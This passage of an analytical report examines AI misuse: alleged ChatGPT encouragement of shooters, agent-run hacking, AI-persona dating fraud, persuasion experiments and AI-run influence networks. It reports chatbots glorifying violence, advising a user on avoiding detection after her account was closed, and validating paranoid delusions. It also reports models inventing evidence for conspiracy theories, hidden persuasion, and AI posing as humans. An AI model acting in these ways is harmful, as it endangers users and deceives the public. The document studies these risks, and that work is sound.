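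But the order of the questions matters too. On the morning of the shooting, the man expressed suicidal thoughts, then asked about firearms and media coverage of mass shootings. An acquaintance who heard this in one conversation would probably have been alarmed. OpenAI argues in court that it could not have known what the man planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

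### More than information

The defence that the answers were public is much weaker for the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother there and then attacked a secondary school. She killed eight people in all and wounded 27 before killing herself. Survivors, relatives and the provincial government are suing OpenAI, and in December 2026 they quoted her conversations with ChatGPT in an amended complaint.

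ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claims that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice on firearms and, on the day of the attack, answered a question about the timing of school shootings, although school hours are common knowledge. The plaintiffs say it also helped her fix a fault in a homemade gun part. A search engine would have been less useful for this, because she could describe her own problem to ChatGPT and get a reply about it. Biosecurity researchers worry about the same kind of troubleshooting in the laboratory, though a gun part is much simpler.

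In other replies, ChatGPT encouraged her, writing that she would be "infamous" and "worshipped" if she killed enough people. Over several months it produced fictional scenes that closely resembled the later attack. The plaintiffs also say that it advised her on avoiding detection after OpenAI had closed her first account. A search engine doesn't offer this kind of encouragement, so comparing AI only with the information on the web would miss it.

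However, a person could have encouraged the attacker just as well as the chatbot, and US prosecutors allege that one did. They have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, saying that she chatted with the teenager for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. Nobody can separate the chatbot's effect from the alleged accomplice's, or know what the teenager would have done without either. The plaintiffs' lawyers also chose which messages to quote.

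OpenAI's automated systems flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). The company closed the account but did not tell the police, although the plaintiffs say its own threat specialists had urged it to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. The company has since asked the court to dismiss the case, citing its users' constitutional right to receive information and ideas.

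Florida's complaint describes other deaths to which ChatGPT allegedly contributed mainly through encouragement. In one case, a man told ChatGPT he suspected his mother of poisoning him, and it replied that he was not crazy. He later killed her and himself. This case hardly fits the five-step chain from content to harm, because the man needed no instructions and ChatGPT's contribution, if any, was to make him more likely to act.

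### What the states allege

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company of aiding mass shooters, encouraging suicide and misleading the public about safety. OpenAI said in response to earlier lawsuits that it has a "zero tolerance" policy on using its tools to assist violence, according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*.

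Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that ChatGPT coached people to hurt or kill themselves or others (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026) and helped users plan attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect and that it will keep adding safeguards. In this reply, OpenAI focused on children and said little about adults who plan violence.

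The eight suits overlap too much to count as eight independent pieces of evidence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states share the same lawyers and that large passages of their complaints are identical. Some or all of the incidents may also predate the version of ChatGPT for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026. California sued separately in November, accusing OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

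The states rely on consumer protection law, so their central question is whether OpenAI misled people about its product's safety. A court could rule against the company without deciding whether an attacker needed ChatGPT to succeed. The chat logs disclosed in these cases may be more informative about uplift than the verdicts.

### When agents do the work

In all of the attacks above, the chatbot gave advice, but a person had to get the weapon, travel to the site and carry out the attack. Hacking and fraud are different because almost all of the work happens on computers, where an agent can do it. Anthropic found that AI carried out or coordinated most of the intrusions the company describes.

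In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist acting alone used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included about 140,000 records that revealed people's political opinions, as well as details of party donors and applications from students, some of them minors. The activist then built an anonymous website where anyone could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement.

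Criminals suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, worked even faster. They broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Members of the group took millions of payment card records from another company, a technology provider, and demanded a ransom.

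The largest fraud case by number of conversations was a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. The studio promised users real people, but about three in four profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas talking with at least 25,000 people. Users who had used up their quota had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting.

Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. A person who typed one message a minute for eight hours would write 480, so the studio would have needed about 350 people working every day to match that. It might have needed half as many if the total includes the customers' own messages. The gain is much clearer here than in any of the violent cases, because no search engine could have held the conversations.

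The pictures came from other companies' models, but the studio still employed some real people to make live video calls, which Claude could not do. These calls persuaded customers that the apps were genuine. A network that could also generate convincing live video might need far fewer of these workers.

Help with every step of the five-step chain raises the chance of harm far more than help with one, which explains much of the difference between advice and action. A chatbot helps a would-be bomber with a step or two, while a team of agents helps a hacker with nearly all of them. An agent also finds out at once whether a command has worked and can easily try again, whereas someone working with explosives or cell cultures may lose days or get hurt. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's report fall in between, because agents can write and post the material but people still have to read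 and believe it.

### Did one person really replace a team?

Anthropic writes that the hackers in its report ran campaigns that "even just a year ago" would have needed many skilled operators. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the claim but relies on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation. The activist's case supports the claim best, because one person broke into 14 organisations and wrote the software for searching the stolen data. The ShinyHunters case is weaker evidence, because criminals were already stealing and selling data on a large scale before they had agents.

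In July 2026, Microsoft published its own account of the theft methods used in another of the cases, a Russian espionage campaign. This supports Anthropic's account of what the hackers did, but it does not show how much less they would have done without AI.

Most of the techniques were familiar. Anthropic says that none of the operations depended on something defenders had never seen, although the activist did exploit an undocumented flaw. The main change was in cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small company takes $10,000 worth of labour and brings in $4,000 on average, so the attack loses money. If agents cut the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $3,000, and thousands of small companies become worth attacking. Thefts then become much more common, though each one does no more harm than before.

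Anthropic cautions that people still made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack, how to make money from it and whether the results were any good. It also cautions that more autonomy did not necessarily mean more harm, because a human directed every step in several of the most serious breaches. The number of steps the AI performed is therefore a poor measure of the threat. An expert who uses AI as a tool against one well-chosen victim may do far more damage than an agent that works alone all night and may only collect a lot of worthless data.

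Counts of stolen records and chat messages do not measure harm. Many stolen records are never used, and Anthropic gives no figure for what the dating apps' customers spent. Losses reported to police, banks or insurers would provide a check independent of AI companies, but they can be attributed to AI only if someone knows AI was involved, and the dating apps' customers could not tell which of their matches were real.

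## Do AI-written falsehoods change what people believe and do?

A person can see a false claim without believing it, believe it only briefly, or believe it for years without acting on it. Most experiments pay people to read a message or talk to a chatbot, then ask what they believe a few minutes later. Some ask again after several weeks, but very few observe what people do. Because this setup guarantees that participants see the claim, the results mostly describe what happens once someone is attentive. Outside an experiment, getting people's attention is a large part of the difficulty for anyone spreading falsehoods.

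### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI can make people believe falsehoods. It reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and only those who answered between 25 and 75 took part. A model then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, in which participants typically sent four or five messages, and they rated their confidence again. Automated fact-checking classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

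The first experiment used GPT-4o without its safeguards, and the second used the ordinary version. The third used ordinary GPT-4o with an instruction to argue only with accurate information. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards. The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
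|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, models that could lie were about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at refuting it. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the ordinary version already tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, but they also wrote about twice as much per conversation as ordinary GPT-4o, which may partly explain the difference.

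In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference the averages don't show. When it argued against the theory, 16% of people moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Its arguments for the theory more often left people thinking there might be something in it, while its arguments against it led a smaller number to give it up almost entirely.

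When the researchers told GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in most conversations and refused in others, so belief fell by 14.0 points. A capable model can therefore resist such instructions, though the other three mostly didn't.

How often a model made false claims had little to do with how much it changed people's beliefs. When arguing for a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89% of the time, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its share of false claims from 23% to 6% and its effect on belief by almost two-thirds. Part of the drop in effect came from conversations in which the model stopped arguing for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of the ordinary model's effect by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context,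 which a sentence-by-sentence fact-check would mostly miss.

In the first experiment, people rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative than those of the model that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, which the misleading model supported. Across all four experiments, people who already trusted AI were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

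The researchers then told everyone who had heard the false case that the AI might have used invented information, and a second model went through the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

This is encouraging, but outside an experiment people rarely get a correction within minutes from someone with a full record of what misled them. Because everyone was corrected before leaving, the experiments also couldn't measure how long the false belief would have lasted without a correction.

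### Believing without posting

In the fourth experiment, people wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to post it. After the model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. After the model argued for the theory, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

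The false case changed private belief about as much as the true one, but it changed what people were willing to say in public much less. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful with claims that might embarrass them. If this also holds outside the experiment, a chatbot's falsehoods should spread poorly, because the people who accept them mostly keep them to themselves. The result is less reassuring about harm people can do without sharing the belief, such as refusing a vaccine. The posts were also imaginary, and people may be more willing to post false claims under a pseudonym.

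### Political opinions and votes

Two large projects in December 2025 measured political persuasion, which need not involve falsehoods. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, opinions moved by 9.4 points in the average condition. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points.

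Some participants only read a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations were more persuasive than these messages, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A short text can therefore achieve about two-thirds of a conversation's effect, as long as people read it.

A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the persuasive effect remained. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. Additional training mattered more, and made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

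The more persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. Asking a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies. When the researchers gave the March 2025 version of GPT-4o that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

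This doesn't show that the falsehoods persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. That result fits the conspiracy experiments, in which models that lied more did not persuade more. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims mattered most, and a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes probably gets more of them wrong. People seem to respond to how much evidence there appears to be, and they can't check it during a conversation.

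In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had AI models talk with people and argue for one of the top two candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics. According to a researcher's summary of the paper, the conversations moved people's preferences more than political video adverts usually do, and about a third of the effect remained after more than a month. Argyle notes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*, that the effects were weakest in the United States.

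Here too, true and false claims persuaded equally well, Science News reports in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. According to a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), the models made inaccurate claims even when the researchers had told them to be truthful, and the inaccurate claims were unevenly spread. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In an election campaign, some people who knew this would end the conversation.

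Human persuaders could already do much of this, so they are the natural comparison. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 paper on nearly 20,000 conversations, compared models with elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI moved opinions by about 5 points more than the experts did and raised more money for charity, as Tadepalli (2026) recounts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. But the experts had to type, so the canvassers lost some of their usual advantages, such as being seen and heard and the social pressure on the other person to be polite.

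### Getting people to act

How much a message changes people's opinions is a poor guide to how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models tried to get 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. A persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. It also made people more likely to give money to the organisation behind the petition.

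Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, how much the AI changed people's opinions was almost unrelated to how many extra signatures it got (correlation 0.05). Giving people a lot of information was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

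The experiments on belief suggest that a false claim meant to keep voters at home would have to convince people who doubt it. The petition experiments suggest that people who already half agree are an easier target, and that pushing them to act may not require a falsehood. But signing a petition takes a minute and is free, and none of the experiments tested whether AI can get people to do something difficult, risky or illegal.

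### Using AI against falsehoods

The same abilities can help correct false beliefs. Shortly before the 2024 American election, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology tested "pre-bunking", which means warning people about a false claim before they meet it, on 4,293 registered voters (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, 2024). Some voters read an AI-written article explaining what was wrong with one of five election rumours, such as a claim about hacking or voter fraud. The others read an article on remote work. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, adapted from a real one.

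On a scale from 0 to 10, belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who didn't get the warning and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who did. The warning made a difference of about half a point, mostly by preventing new belief rather than reducing existing belief. A smaller difference remained a week later. The warning also raised confidence that officials would count the nation's votes correctly by about 0.2 points, but this effect was gone after a week. The warning worked about equally well for supporters of both parties.

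Human-reviewed articles did no better than purely AI-written ones, so defenders could respond to a new rumour within minutes. People first had to refine the AI's instructions, according to *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026), a university report on the journal study.

The rumour article raised belief by 0.43 points out of 10, or about 4 out of 100. Conversations with GPT-4o about conspiracy theories raised it by 12 to 14 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the people and claims were different, but it fits the finding that a conversation persuades more than a page of text.

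Corrections can work even when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited Americans with conspiratorial views about the July 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Within 11 days of each event, a conversation with an AI lowered belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale more than an unrelated chat did, and by about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts. When hardly anything was known about the attacker, the model relied less on evidence and more on asking questions and advising patience.

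One to two months later, the researchers asked the same people about other events. Those who had talked to the AI about the first assassination attempt on Trump were less likely to suspect a cover-up of the second. Those who had talked to it about Kirk were no less suspicious about a later church shooting, though they scored slightly lower on conspiracy beliefs in general.

Telling people that a text comes from AI seems to do little to stop it from misleading them. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people, in which a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A warning about AI-generated information lowered their general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence, whereas a rebuttal of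 the article's content did. Labels on AI-written text may therefore make people more suspicious of everything AI produces, including corrections, without protecting them from a particular falsehood.

### The case that the danger is exaggerated

All of these experiments supply an audience. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that AI helps least with finding one. They argue that producing more falsehoods increases readership only if there was a shortage before, and there was none, since anyone who wants a false story about an election can already find plenty. The average internet user reads very little misinformation, and a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions reads most of it because they look for it.

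Attention is also limited, so a new falsehood has to displace something else people would have read. Better-written falsehoods would not change much either, because most people get their news from a few large outlets and would never see them. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misleading content.

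Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't panic yet*, add evidence from political advertising, on which campaigns spend billions to little effect. In one experiment, more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 adverts over eight months, with minimal impact. Simon and Altay accept that conversations with AI can change minds, but point out that the studies showing this paid their participants, who might not have had the conversations otherwise.

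The argument about demand is convincing for posts and articles, and it explains why cheaper text alone should change little. But Simon and Altay acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with strong news media. Even if average exposure is low, the few heavy consumers could still do harm, since they might threaten election workers or attack somebody. Simon and Altay also offered the reassurance in 2025 that models might be more persuasive when the evidence supported their claims, but the conspiracy experiments found no such advantage on average when the models were allowed to lie.

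Simon (2026) has since accepted the new results on persuasion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, but doubts that they easily translate into influence. Linch (2026) reaches a similar view in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world. This lack of evidence is informative because campaigns have strong reasons to use anything that works, but an effect of one or two points in an election would be hard to notice.

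### Is a private conversation different?

The obvious reply to the sceptics is that a chatbot, unlike a post in a feed, does not need to compete for attention, because its users come to it, trust it and talk to it every day. Somebody who controls the chatbot could slip an argument into conversations about other things. Something like this happened in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. People noticed because the insertions were so clumsy, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

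For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search, voice and other familiar features, which 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other users had an unmodified chatbot. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, as in the usual experiments.

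| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so 0.034 of one is a very small change. The effect of the hidden persuasion was barely statistically significant. The estimate of 1 percentage point has an interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the data are compatible with no effect and with one that could decide a close election.

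The most obvious reason for the small effect is that people rarely discussed anything relevant. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the app, and by the end 60% had seen at least one mention of basic income. Even so, the subject came up in only about 3.4% of conversations.

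Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Adjusting for people who never received the intended argument doubles the estimate to 0.068, which is still about a fifth of 0.36. The arguments were also much shorter. The median conversation had 54 words in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings for the argument received it more than twice as often as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded.

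The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If it faded as much as the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured, about 0.14 would remain after a month, which is still four times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

Users of the persuasive chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried harder to persuade its users would probably lose more of them. It might also lose some of its influence, since *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes experiments in which a chatbot was less convincing when it seemed partisan.

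This is the best available evidence against the idea that an assistant can quietly change its users' politics. Velez and colleagues made persuasion easier by paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and choosing a subject on which few Americans hold firm views. But the chatbot was restrained, had no special training in persuasion and argued about one policy for only eight weeks. It also argued for an opinion, and a false answer to a factual question might be more persuasive because the user has asked for it and may have no prior view to defend.

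People who ask chatbots about politics do not currently seem to be worse informed than people who use search engines. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports a British experiment in which people researched political topics with one or the other. It concludes that the shift towards AI may not increase belief in political misinformation. The experiment used ordinary chatbots that had not been told to mislead.

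The cost of getting people to talk to a chatbot is another obstacle for an outside propagandist. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning is far easier to expand, because few people will agree to discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot.

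People may be more willing to talk to someone they take for a friend. In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned that chatbots might pose as people, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation, but set the idea aside as "entirely speculative". Chatbots have since posed as people and formed relationships. On the dating apps that Anthropic reported, users chatted voluntarily with AI personas, even though they had to pay to continue. The operators wanted money and had no political aim. The experiment with the hidden persuader is a poor guide to what such operators could achieve politically, because its users knew they were talking to a machine. No published experiment appears to have measured what people come to believe after weeks of talking to an AI that they think is a person.

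## Can networks of AI-run accounts reach real audiences?

Researchers running persuasion experiments recruit people to read their messages, but a propagandist has to find an audience. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake accounts, tried to influence the American election on Twitter. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a later study found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

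In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could do better than the 2016 operation. Relying on human staff made that operation costly and slow, and limited how many messages it could try out. They warn of "swarms" of AI agents that would not have these limits.

### How a swarm would work

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their wording, adapt to how people and platforms respond, need little human supervision, and can work across platforms.

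Suppose someone uses a swarm of AI agents to convince a town that its hospital is about to close. The agents have belonged to the town's parenting, football and politics groups for months. Each raises the rumour in the style of its own group, and other agents agree. A resident who belongs to two of the groups hears the rumour from people who seem unconnected, and takes this as evidence that it is true. The agents repeat the versions that spread and drop the rest, and real residents begin to pass the rumour on.

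The crucial step is to create a false appearance of independent agreement, which the article calls synthetic consensus. It relies on the same mistake agents made with the invented Rowan wristband, taking copies of one claim for independent sources.

Faking a majority takes fewer comments in a small discussion than in a large one. In a hypothetical discussion with 30 comments for a policy and 70 against, one operator could create a 53% majority in favour by adding 50 comments. If there were 3,000 comments for and 7,000 against, the operator would need to add more than 4,000 to create a majority.

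Parts of such networks already exist. Anthropic describes an operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, whose members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. In the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that hundreds of agents had opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and posted false claims with minimal human involvement. Iran, China and groups in Israel were behind these campaigns, which the reporters called crude.

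The rest is mostly forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues themselves call the harms they describe "conditional claims that may materialize". In many of the operations that Anthropic describes, people chose the message and AI only wrote it out, whereas a swarm would improve its own tactics. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa, recommends measuring how far a campaign has each property of a swarm, since a campaign can be partly automated. It lists perceived consensus among the effects researchers still need to study.

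### Does false agreement work?

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested part of the idea on a simulated social network. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a new hashtag to 40 agents representing ordinary users, half of them sympathetic and half opposed. In the first version, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were, and in the third, they also agreed on a joint strategy every five rounds. Each version ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

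| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' re-shares that promoted teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Diversity of the audience (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Once the campaign agents could identify their teammates, they promoted one another without instructions on how to coordinate. Ordinary agents re-shared campaign posts 59% more often when the campaign agents had a joint strategy than when those agents had only the goal. But the posts drew no more comments, and the audience did not become more varied. Sympathetic agents typically adopted the hashtag after seeing a few posts. Opposed agents took much longer, though they adopted it fastest when the campaign had a joint strategy.

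So coordination helped, mainly with an audience that was already receptive. The simulation did not measure whether the ordinary agents thought most others agreed, and an agent can use a hashtag without believing its message. The simulation may also overstate the effect on people, because the earlier study of energy policies and a messaging app found that language models generally need fewer examples than people before copying others.

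Larger simulations have the same weakness. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded what each agent saw and how its beliefs changed. Schroeder configured those beliefs as variables, so the system can show how a campaign might spread through a network, but not whether it would change people's minds.

There is good reason to think people respond to apparent popularity. But none of these studies put real people among agents posing as independent users and measured what those people came to believe, so the central claim about synthetic consensus is plausible but untested.

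### Nine operations on one scale

The Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, grades an influence operation by how far its material spreads. Anthropic applied it to eight of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report.

| Category | How far the material gets | Anthropic's cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Kenyan political posts |
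| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without real communities taking it up | French network of news sites; Malaysian election platform; MEK-linked operation |
| Three | Several platforms, with real communities taking it up | Three Iranian state bodies; Bangladeshi fake news; campaign directed by the United Arab Emirates |
| Four | News media outside social networks carry it | Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic |
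| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | None |
| Six | It leads to a policy response, violence or other concrete action | None |

Anthropic gave no rating to the ninth case, in which four people used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media.

In the lowest-rated operation, which was also one of the simplest, one person in Kenya had Claude write batches of exactly 50 posts, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. According to Anthropic, the posts reached only a circle of fake accounts and local influencers. In Malaysia, a commercial platform ran about a thousand fake accounts and targeted all 222 parliamentary constituencies, but Anthropic found no sign that real communities took up its material.

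Some of the ratings look too high. In the Bangladeshi case, a single operator generated at least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic rated the case Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, which fits the usual definition of Category Two better.

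The scale also doesn't measure audience size, so a video with 500 viewers on each of three platforms can rank above one with a million viewers in a single community. Anthropic sees operations while their operators are still preparing material, and it stopped several before they could find an audience. This early intervention partly explains its overall finding that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement.

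### Seventy websites and a radio station

The French network produced the most text. A digital advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some articles were original, and others were slanted versions of real journalists' work. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on and shared the articles.

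The network worked for whoever paid, and the same story might appear with opposite political slants on different sites. Its 318 articles on the Democratic Republic of Congo mostly supported that country's government. On 11 September 2025 its sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Few people seem to have noticed the network. Most of its articles drew little observable engagement, and many of the accounts that followed it were themselves fake. Anthropic rated it Category Two. An older network might have done better. The agency had registered these sites only in mid-2025, and they began with no readers and offered no obvious reason to visit.

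A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, supplied material to Radio Lengo Songo. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. The operator chose the topics and talking points, which mostly favoured Russia and the local government and attacked France and the opposition. The operator used Claude to turn them into scripts, posts and briefings.

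The station broadcast the material daily, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. The operator also gave journalists places on a Russian training scheme in exchange for airtime on the national broadcaster. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four.

The station had been on air for years before ChatGPT existed, so AI did not create its audience. Claude reduced the cost of producing broadcasts and managing the station. The operator used it to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to help decide which staff to dismiss. Anthropic gives no listening figures and can't say how much less the station would have broadcast without AI.

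The two operations differ in many ways besides distribution, including language, subject and country, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of distribution. But they fit the pattern across Anthropic's cases, in which the widest genuine reach came through state media. Even an established channel does not guarantee a large audience. One post that Anthropic traced to the Russian state-media case had only about 2,000 views.

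### Why ten times the posts may not bring ten times the readers

Take an invented news site with 1,000 regular visitors, each of whom reads three articles a day.

| Articles published per day | Regular visitors | Articles read per day, in total | Readers per article, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 15,000 |

If a site with 1,000 visitors publishes 100 articles instead of ten, it still has 1,000 visitors, and each article gets a tenth of the readers. Moving the original ten articles to an outlet with 50,000 visitors would multiply the readership by 50 without any more AI-written text.

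Real audiences can grow, and publishing more articles gives a site more chances of a hit. If each article had a 1-in-10,000 chance of becoming widely popular, independently of the others, a network with 8,913 articles would have a 59% chance of at least one hit. This is the best argument for publishing in volume, but it is weaker when the articles rewrite the same few stories, because they are likely to fail for the same reasons.

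Text that is easy to produce therefore helps propagandists most when they already have an audience, or when AI can also help them win one. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI-run accounts to win audiences by joining communities and staying there. Websites that nobody visits provide little evidence about whether this would work.

### Borrowing somebody else's audience

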